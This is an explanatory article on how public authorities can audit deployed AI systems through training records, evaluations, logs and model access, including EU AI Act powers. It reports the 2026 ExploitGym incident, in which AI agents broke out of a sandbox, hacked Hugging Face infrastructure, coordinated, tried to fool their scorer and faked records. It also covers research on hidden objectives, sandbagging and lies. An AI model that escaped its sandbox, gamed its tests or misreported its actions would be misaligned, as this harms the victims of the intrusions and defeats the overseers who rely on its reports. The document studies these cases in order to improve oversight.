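# State audits of deployed AI systems: inspecting training records, evaluations and operational logs

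## What a state audit of an AI system is

A state audit of an AI system is an examination in which a public body uses legal powers to establish whether the system and the companies behind it comply with the rules that apply to them. The body may be a product regulator, a data protection office or a specialist AI agency, and the term "audit authority" covers all of them. Usually the system is already in use, so the authority can examine the product itself as well as how engineers trained and tested it and what it has done since people began to rely on it.

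*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. Accountants carry out such evaluations every day without the state being involved. An audit is a state audit when the company is legally required to give the auditor access, the company does not choose the auditor, and the findings have consequences, such as an order to correct the system, a fine, or removal from the market.

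Most scrutiny of AI today lacks at least one of these. Internal audit, by a company's own staff, lacks the first two. Internal auditors often see the most, and early enough to change the product, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find their audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private auditing of the leading AI developers, describes internal audit as companies "checking their own homework".

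Certification comes closer to a state audit. For some high-risk systems, EU law requires an assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state. A notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, so its findings have consequences. But the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, generally chooses and pays the body. Brundage and colleagues worry about this arrangement in AI auditing and want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

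In voluntary testing, a company invites outsiders to examine a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, this mostly happens under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Voluntary testing can still produce unwelcome findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, with access to unpublished material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that a certain catastrophic risk was very low, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on that finding.

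The categories can mix. Brundage and colleagues would leave the auditing to private firms, since they doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise and speed, and would have a public-interest body hold those firms accountable. If a law made such audits compulsory and took the choice of auditor away from the company being audited, they would have all three features, regardless of who employed the inspectors.

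### An example: the benefits assistant

In an invented example, a national benefits agency uses an AI assistant that reads applications for housing support, summarises each one for a caseworker and marks some for a fraud check. A software firm built the assistant by taking a general-purpose model, bought from a large AI company, and training it further on 200,000 of the agency's past decisions. After a year, a charity notices that seasonal workers, whose income varies, wait far longer for their money than other applicants. The audit authority opens an investigation.

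The software firm is the provider of the assistant, the AI company is the provider of the underlying model, and the agency is the deployer, meaning it uses the system in its own work. Verma and colleagues list social welfare systems among the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. The records that matter to the authority are training records, evaluations and operational logs.

The **training manifest** is an itemised record of a training run: data sources and their versions, filters, settings, code version and computing used. The phrase is a convenience, not a statutory term. This case has two manifests, one for the bought-in model and one for the software firm's further training. The firm's manifest might show that the 200,000 decisions include those from three years when caseworkers treated irregular income as a sign of fraud.

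The **evaluation harness** is the software and material used to test a model: tasks, prompts, tools, settings and scoring rules. Perhaps the firm tested the assistant on 5,000 applications, almost none of them from seasonal workers. Or perhaps the scoring rule counted a case as correct whenever the applicant was paid, however late.

**Operational logs** are time-stamped records of the deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions, and of changes to the system. The authority could use them to work out how often the assistant flagged seasonal workers, and whether that rate jumped in the week the AI company switched to a new version of its model.

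The agency has most of the logs, the software firm has the harness and its own manifest, and the AI company has the manifest for the underlying model. An authority with powers over only the agency could show that something went wrong but might never find out why.

### The weights, and the levels of access

These records are separate from the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines. The weights are the most valuable thing the company owns, and a competitor with a copy would avoid the cost of training. A security agency would worry more about misuse, because a stolen copy runs without the filters and monitoring the company applies to its own service, and nobody can recall it. An authority that kept copies of several companies' weights would become a target for theft.

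Companies also resist giving access that doesn't include the weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to work out some of its characteristics, extract pieces of its training data, or use its answers to train an imitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes another risk, that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next without copying anything.

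So auditors can have different degrees of access. The standard terms for these degrees come largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The table applies them to the benefits assistant.

| Access | What the inspector can do | With the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit made-up applications that differ only in the pattern of income |
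| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close each application came to a fraud flag |
| White-box | Examine or compute with the internals, including weights and activations (the values the model computes while it handles an input), and train the model further | Look for an internal feature that tracks irregular income and drives the flag |
| Outside-the-box | See documents, code, data and internal test results | Read the manifests, the harness and the logs |

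Supervised access can apply to any of the categories in the table. The inspector works on equipment the provider controls, and can view material or run computations on it but cannot take a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a version for the model itself, which they call "de facto white-box" access. With it, auditors can run any analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Inspectors can examine documents under similar controls. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire, and a record of every file an inspector opens, all routine in other industries. They think such measures can probably contain the security risks, though the company has to provide staff time to run them.

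They also treat time as a separate part of access. Four days of full white-box access may be less useful than two months with good documents. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers disagree about how deep an audit must go. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box testing alone misses too much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, which documents cannot guarantee. Both positions allow for an audit that combines queries with records.

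### The breaches of summer 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested outside scrutiny of AI companies in practice. Both happened during the companies' internal testing, so neither is a pure case of a deployed system. But they involved logs, test materials and questions about training, as an audit of a deployed system would.

The first involved ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. By OpenAI's account, agents began on 8 July to exploit a vulnerability in Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages, which gave them access to the internet. There they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts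 of its production infrastructure, and they obtained four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

It had received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected odd network activity from an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took Artifactory offline and fixed the problems they had found, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

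OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in, so an audit authority that relied on complaints would probably not have heard from them. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

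### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them spend six days at its offices over three visits, and they took no payment.

They learned that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, and none of this activity was visible from outside the company.

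The two sides negotiated the terms, however, and on 29 July they agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

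The researchers' access was also limited. They could not query the main model in the attack, an unreleased research model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for. On the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader search. This was generous, and METR credits OpenAI for it, but the decision was entirely OpenAI's.

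The researchers had far too much to read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them. Legal powers would not have solved this problem for an authority with the same three people and six days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some detail on how the main model was trained. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. In a footnote, METR writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these considerations affected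 its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but an inspector whom the company had to admit would not need to weigh these considerations.

Members of the US Congress sought more information by letter. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for the logs on 10 August. On 2 September he complained that he still did not have them, and that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. A week later Blumenthal (2026), a senator, asked whether OpenAI had refused the reviewers anything and wrote, citing press reports, that it had given them data on a single week. That is roughly right for the transcripts, nearly all of which date from 7 July or later, although the agreed period was longer. He also noted that other researchers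 had since found, on an abandoned German website, nearly 20,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Companies that receive such letters are given a deadline but are not obliged to answer.

The breach also did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*).

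Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a US federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work.

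## What an auditor can and cannot establish without the weights

The claim that an authority can audit an AI system "without the weights" can mean two things. It can mean that the authority does not need to possess the weights, so it never takes a copy away. It can also mean that the authority does not need to examine the model's internals at all and can rely on queries, documents and logs. The second claim is much stronger, and arguments about possession do not support it.

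The claim that an auditor doesn't need to possess the weights holds up fairly well. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor use an interface to the provider's machines to run attacks guided by the model's internals, study its inner workings and train it further.

Such an interface is hard to build because some outputs reveal the weights indirectly. If it returned each weight multiplied by the activation feeding into it, for example, an inspector might be able to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. They also describe a workaround in which auditors write their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real system. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic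 and the UK AI Security Institute of software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but so far it has covered only small systems not in production.

Whether an authority can do without the internals depends on what it is trying to find out.

### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues made their argument in early 2024, nearly all the publicly known outside audits that AI companies had invited were black-box. Some in the industry wanted audits to stay that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

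Querying a model can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot prove that none does, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Access to the model's activations offers a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in a sample of conversations. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of harmless conversations. If it succeeds, the auditor has learned only that the model represents the user's politics, not that it panders to them.

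Black-box testing has other limits. The auditor sees only the combined output of the model and the filters around it, and so cannot tell which of them failed. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When auditors ask a language model to explain a decision, its explanation tends not to match how it reached the decision. Safety training often hides a harmful ability without removing it, so a little further training on harmful examples brings it back. An auditor who can train the model can test for this directly.

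Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look and lets them trace a problem to its cause. If they know that the people who rated the model's answers came from an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to test for. If they have the company's own test results, they can focus on what the company didn't test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Internal reports can also show what a developer knew about a risk and what it did next, which an authority could not learn from the weights.

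However, Casper and colleagues mostly surveyed techniques. They gave good reasons to think that deeper access improves an audit, but did not measure by how much.

### Access, data and computing compared

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor performs with different combinations of data, computing power and access to the model. A "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task, stood in for the auditor, and its number of parameters stood for computing power. They gave the probe access first to only the model's output, then to the raw score or probabilities behind it, then to the model's hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They trained a probe 64 times for each combination and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where these exist, an auditor who lacks one resource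 can make up for it with another.

They tried this on three tasks. One was to estimate a fairness gap, meaning the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for reasonably large probes, and a bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is in the outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has nearly all the relevant information. For an authority asking whether the benefits assistant flags seasonal workers more often than others, a year of logged decisions should be more useful than inspecting the model's internals.

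Another task was to detect a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. Goyal and colleagues used substitute answers that had the opposite verdict but that the model had produced with similar confidence. Given only the prediction, the probe did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the score used for both this task and the lie detection described below. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen faked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect detector gives 1.

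With predictions alone, the AUROC was about 0.50. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Access to all of these brought the AUROC to roughly 0.69, although the average includes cases where the probe had only one query per model to learn from. Detection depends heavily on how skilled the cheat is. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder version that ignored confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. An inspector who runs the query personally on the provider's equipment also gives the developer fewer chances to swap the answer.

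The last task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The lies came from a public collection of transcripts in which hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs for the largest probe:

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
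|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor without access to hidden layers can therefore nearly make up for it with thirty times the data, but the 0.90 relies on word probabilities, which require grey-box access. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers beat 100 with one, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

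Even with an AUROC of 0.90, most of the replies a lie detector flags can be honest. At one plausible setting, such a detector would catch 78 of every 100 lies and wrongly flag 15 of every 100 honest replies. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, then among 10,000 replies it would flag 78 lies and 1,485 honest replies. An inspector could use the flags to choose which replies to check, but they would not survive a challenge in court as evidence.

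The results were much worse for unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed lies and tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data generally made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, and more access also made them worse in some cases. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which are little help in detecting lies that arise in other ways. An authority investigating a deployed system will usually be looking for lies that nobody has labelled yet, so it should probably expect a result closer to 0.67.

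These experiments cover only part of what an authority does. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the language models were tested on benchmark transcripts, not real use. Other methods might learn more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not test documents, training data or deployment logs, so an authority cannot use the study to judge how much access it could give up in return for good records.

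### What logs can show by themselves

There is some evidence on logs from elsewhere. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, worked out which facts about a case best predict an AI system's decision, using only decisions it had already made. They needed no access to the model and sent it no new queries. They fit a simple formula in which each fact pushes the predicted decision up or down:

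decision ≈ F( f₁(fact 1) + f₂(fact 2) + … + G )

G is the best guess when nothing is known about the case, each f is the amount one fact adds to or subtracts from that guess, and F turns the total into a probability. Hiding facts at random during fitting makes each f reflect that fact's average effect across different sets of other known facts. The fact with the largest effect is the most informative.

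Rawal and colleagues tried the method on data that The Markup, a news outlet, had collected to audit Amazon's product recommendations. Auditors without access to Amazon's system usually train an imitation of it and study that. The researchers found that equally accurate imitations gave different explanations, which would let a company blame an unwelcome finding on the auditor's choice of imitation. When they worked directly from the records, they found that it mattered whether a product was an Amazon brand, and also whether Amazon was the seller, which the imitations had missed. They ran ten further experiments on systems built to hide their reliance on race or gender from the standard explanation tools. Their method identified the hidden factor more than 89% of the time in every experiment. The standard tools identified it at most 5% of the time, with one exception.

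The method finds what predicts a model's output, which may not be what causes it. Logs from the benefits assistant might show that irregular income predicts a fraud flag, even though the model is responding to something that often accompanies irregular income, such as frequent changes of address. Black-box tests with made-up applications could show which of the two affects the flag.

### Hidden objectives

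A model may also have learned to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and to conceal it. Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a goal in a 2025 auditing game. They gave a language model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure of success to score well), and trained the model not to reveal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to API access (queries sent through the provider's interface) did not.

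The game does not prove that auditors need the weights, though people often cite it as proof. It had four teams and one model, and only one team went without deeper access. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the training data alone would have helped the losing team. An authority could demand that data as a record without touching the model.

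In a larger experiment, by contrast, the most successful tool was a black-box one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and trained them all not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. With the black-box tool, this rose to 58.0%. A second model supplied varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, outside the chat format.

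Tools that read or altered the model's internals did not match this. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four points on models trained harder not to confess. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

This is a problem for the view that deeper access is always better, but the failure was partly the agent's. In one case a white-box tool turned up signs of competitive programming problems, which was close to the model's secret that it faked solutions to impossible coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Human experts or more capable agents might have followed the clue. The best black-box tools also required more than ordinary customer access. Many commercial services do not let users bypass the chat format, so an authority would have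 to ask the provider for that option. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a regulator cannot accuse a company of ten things in the hope that one is true.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate 2025 auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, which makes any result from queries less certain.

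### Whether it is the right model

An authority that tests a system by querying it assumes that it is reaching the model the public uses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise one model and secretly serve another. To avoid detection, the provider can try to recognise test queries and treat them differently, or mix answers from the two models at random.

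Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether a provider has swapped the advertised model for another. The one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one natural-looking query per prompt, so a provider would struggle to spot it. But it compares the service's replies with samples from the advertised model, so someone must have that model's weights. Anyone can do this if the weights are public, but for a closed model the authority would need the provider to run a reference copy while an inspector watched. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider that changes its deployment, because they compare the service with one fixed configuration of the model.

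Supervised access makes it simpler to check that the model under test is the one in production. The provider computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of the weights on its production servers, and the inspector compares it with the hash of the tested model. The inspector still has to trust the machine that reports the hash, but no longer has to guess from the style of the answers whether the two models match.

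### What the weights would not reveal

Even an authority that had the weights would lack much of the information it needs about a deployed system. Brundage and colleagues note that the same model can behave quite differently depending on its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), its filters, its tools and the rules that route users between models. A company can change any of these after the audit without changing the weights. It may also have other models, for internal use or for particular customers, that are riskier than the one it offered for inspection.

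Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how well the auditor can check what the company says. At the lowest level, auditors have only queries and a few documents, and they take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, they have grey-box access and samples of training and testing logs, and they repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but probably not a hidden training run or a long-running deception. To detect those, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access to every model, training data, detailed records of computing use and the authority to examine anything. The computing records seem to be what would expose a hidden training run, because an inspector could study a declared model for months and learn nothing about an undeclared one.

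Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a larger one. That suits testing before launch. An authority investigating a deployed system usually starts from a complaint or a suspicion, so the table below matches access to the question being investigated rather than to the size of the release. The rows on group differences, substituted answers and lies rest mainly on the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. The other rows involve more judgement.

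| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Is supervised access to internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system treat one group worse than another? | Operational logs, and a way to tell who belongs to each group | No |
| Which facts about a case predict the decision? | Operational logs | No |
| Does changing one fact change the decision? | Black-box queries | No |
| What went into training, and what problems did the company know about? | Training manifest, the data itself, internal reports | No |
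| Did the company's tests really give the results it reported? | Evaluation harness, and enough queries to repeat the tests | Usually not, unless the model behaves differently under test |
| Is the model under test the one the public uses? | Deployment records and a hash of the weights in production | **Yes**, for a firm answer |
| Did the provider pass on the system's real answer? | Raw scores for a crude cheat, hidden layers for a careful one | **Yes**, or the inspector runs the query on the provider's equipment |
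| Does the model tell lies of a familiar kind? | Replies, word probabilities and thousands of labelled examples | **Yes**, if there are only a hundred or so examples |
| Does it tell lies of a new kind? | Nothing tested so far is reliable | It may help, but can also make detection worse |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Unusual kinds of query find some; training data may find more | **Yes**, if those find nothing and the suspicion is serious |
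| Does it have dangerous abilities that safety training hides? | Queries to a version without safeguards | **Yes**, to check whether further training brings them back |
| Has the company declared all its models and training runs? | Records of computing use, and the right to look anywhere | No; the internals of declared models would not help |

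## The European Union's powers of access and inspection

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, public authorities can demand much of the access that outside evaluators now have to negotiate. Their powers depend on what they are inspecting. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as welfare. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act at EU level, oversees many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It also supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products.

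The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In July, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union had amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which specifies which systems only the AI Office supervises and how its officials may inspect them.

Under much of the Act, an authority starts with the least intrusive means that could answer its question and goes further only if that falls short. Some articles require this order, while others leave it to the authority's judgement. The difference matters most for source code and weights.

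### National authorities and high-risk systems

A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether products on the EU market obey the law. Each member state designates its own for AI. Under *Article 74*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the financial supervisor normally acts as this authority for high-risk AI in banking. For much of the AI used in policing, border control and the courts, the authority is a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

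An authority that suspects a problem with a high-risk system can begin by examining the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets. The provider must give it full access to these, as far as the authority needs them for its task. In the benefits case, the software firm would have to provide access to the 200,000 past decisions it trained on, the 5,000 applications it tested with and the documents describing both. The inspectors might not receive copies, because Article 74 allows access through an API or other remote tools, subject to security safeguards.

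The authority can also test the system. Article 74 extends the EU's general law on product inspections, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI. That law lets authorities make unannounced visits and obtain product samples under a cover identity, and for AI they can do both remotely. Posing as an ordinary customer would help if a provider recognises test queries and treats them differently. For AI, the law also covers deployers, so the authority could ask the benefits agency for its records.

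The authority can access source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system satisfies the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose the software firm's documents state that irregular income plays no part in the fraud flag, yet made-up applications that differ only in the pattern of income get different results. The documents cannot settle whether irregular income affects the flag, but the code that prepares each application for the model might. The word "or" means the authority can ask for that code without first trying every possible check.

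Article 74 does not mention weights, and it is not obvious whether authorities may inspect them. The omission is odd because an AI system's source code mostly describes how to train and run the model, while much of what determines its decisions is in the weights. The rule seems to have been written for conventional software, where the code determines what the program does. An authority could argue that its general powers under Regulation 2019/1020, which Article 74 leaves intact, extend to the weights. A provider could reply that lawmakers who restricted access to source code so tightly would not have left access to something more valuable to a general clause.

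### The AI Office and systems built on a company's own model

The AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. One example is a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. The Office also supervises AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

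The Office can start an inquiry on its own initiative, in response to a complaint, or at the request of a national authority. It has four months to tell that authority whether it will act. The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation, but it can use its powers before opening one.

These powers are in Article 75a, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added in July. The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. If the Office issues a decision, the company must answer or face a fine, though it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 75a does not require the Office to try a simple request first. The two conditions in Article 74 still apply when the Office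 wants source code.

The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, give access to its AI systems, and explain them. An order to keep data is most useful early, before the company routinely deletes old logs.

Then there are inspections, remote or on site. The officials must tell the company what they are investigating and why, and must inform the national authority beforehand. On site they may:

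- enter business premises, land or property in the Union
- examine books, data and other material, whatever it is stored on
- take copies or extracts
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had none of these powers and relied on OpenAI to supply the data. An official with these powers could look through the stored records directly and question staff about what the records leave out, such as what OpenAI's on-call staff knew when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

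Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter premises, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. But the judge may not demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision was lawful. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

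Article 75a doesn't mention weights either. Officials may copy "data and other records", and weights are data in the ordinary sense of the word, so a literal reading would let officials take a copy of them. A company could reasonably object that, according to the preamble to the amending law, the Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. Copying source code during an inspection would look very much like a way to avoid the conditions in Article 74, and a company would probably say the same about weights. It could also argue that taking a copy is excessive when officials can examine the model on the company's own machines.

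### General-purpose models

For the models themselves, the AI Office usually starts by talking to providers. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's "first tool of choice" and expects to hold more of them now that it has enforcement powers.

The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. This is the Act's category for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm.

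After the summer's breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing an earlier news story, reports that the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

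On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc, and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the inquiry had not publicly gone beyond examining documents.

The Commission can demand access to a model without opening proceedings. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This condition does not apply when the Office is investigating systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, can prompt such an investigation. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss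 incidents in which models escaped control.

The AI Office must review documents before it examines a model when checking compliance, but in systemic-risk investigations this order is only its usual practice. It may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of access. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model it wants to reach, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These standards matter because an evaluation that needs a hundred thousand queries is impractical through an interface that allows one a minute.

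The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Under Article 2(2) of the regulation, it may include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and possibly more

The provider must give access, without undue delay, to every element of the model needed for the evaluation. It may not impose technical or other restrictions that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

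European law does not rule out access to the weights, but the Commission has to show that the purpose of the evaluation calls for it. If the Commission wants to learn what data a model was trained on, the manifest and the data should be enough, and a demand for the weights would be hard to justify. To check for dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden, evaluators need to train the model further, so access that lets them do so is clearly appropriate.

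The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy, but its decision must set the conditions of access, which could include working on the provider's equipment instead of taking a copy. Supervised access is enough for nearly every test that auditors know how to run, so the Commission would need an unusual reason to demand a copy.

Only the implementing regulation, which the Commission wrote, mentions weights. Article 92 itself refers to APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is probably broad enough to include weights, since source code is only an example, but providers have a lot at stake and may challenge that reading in court. While the implementing rules were still in draft, the law firm CMS pointed out that they could require access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

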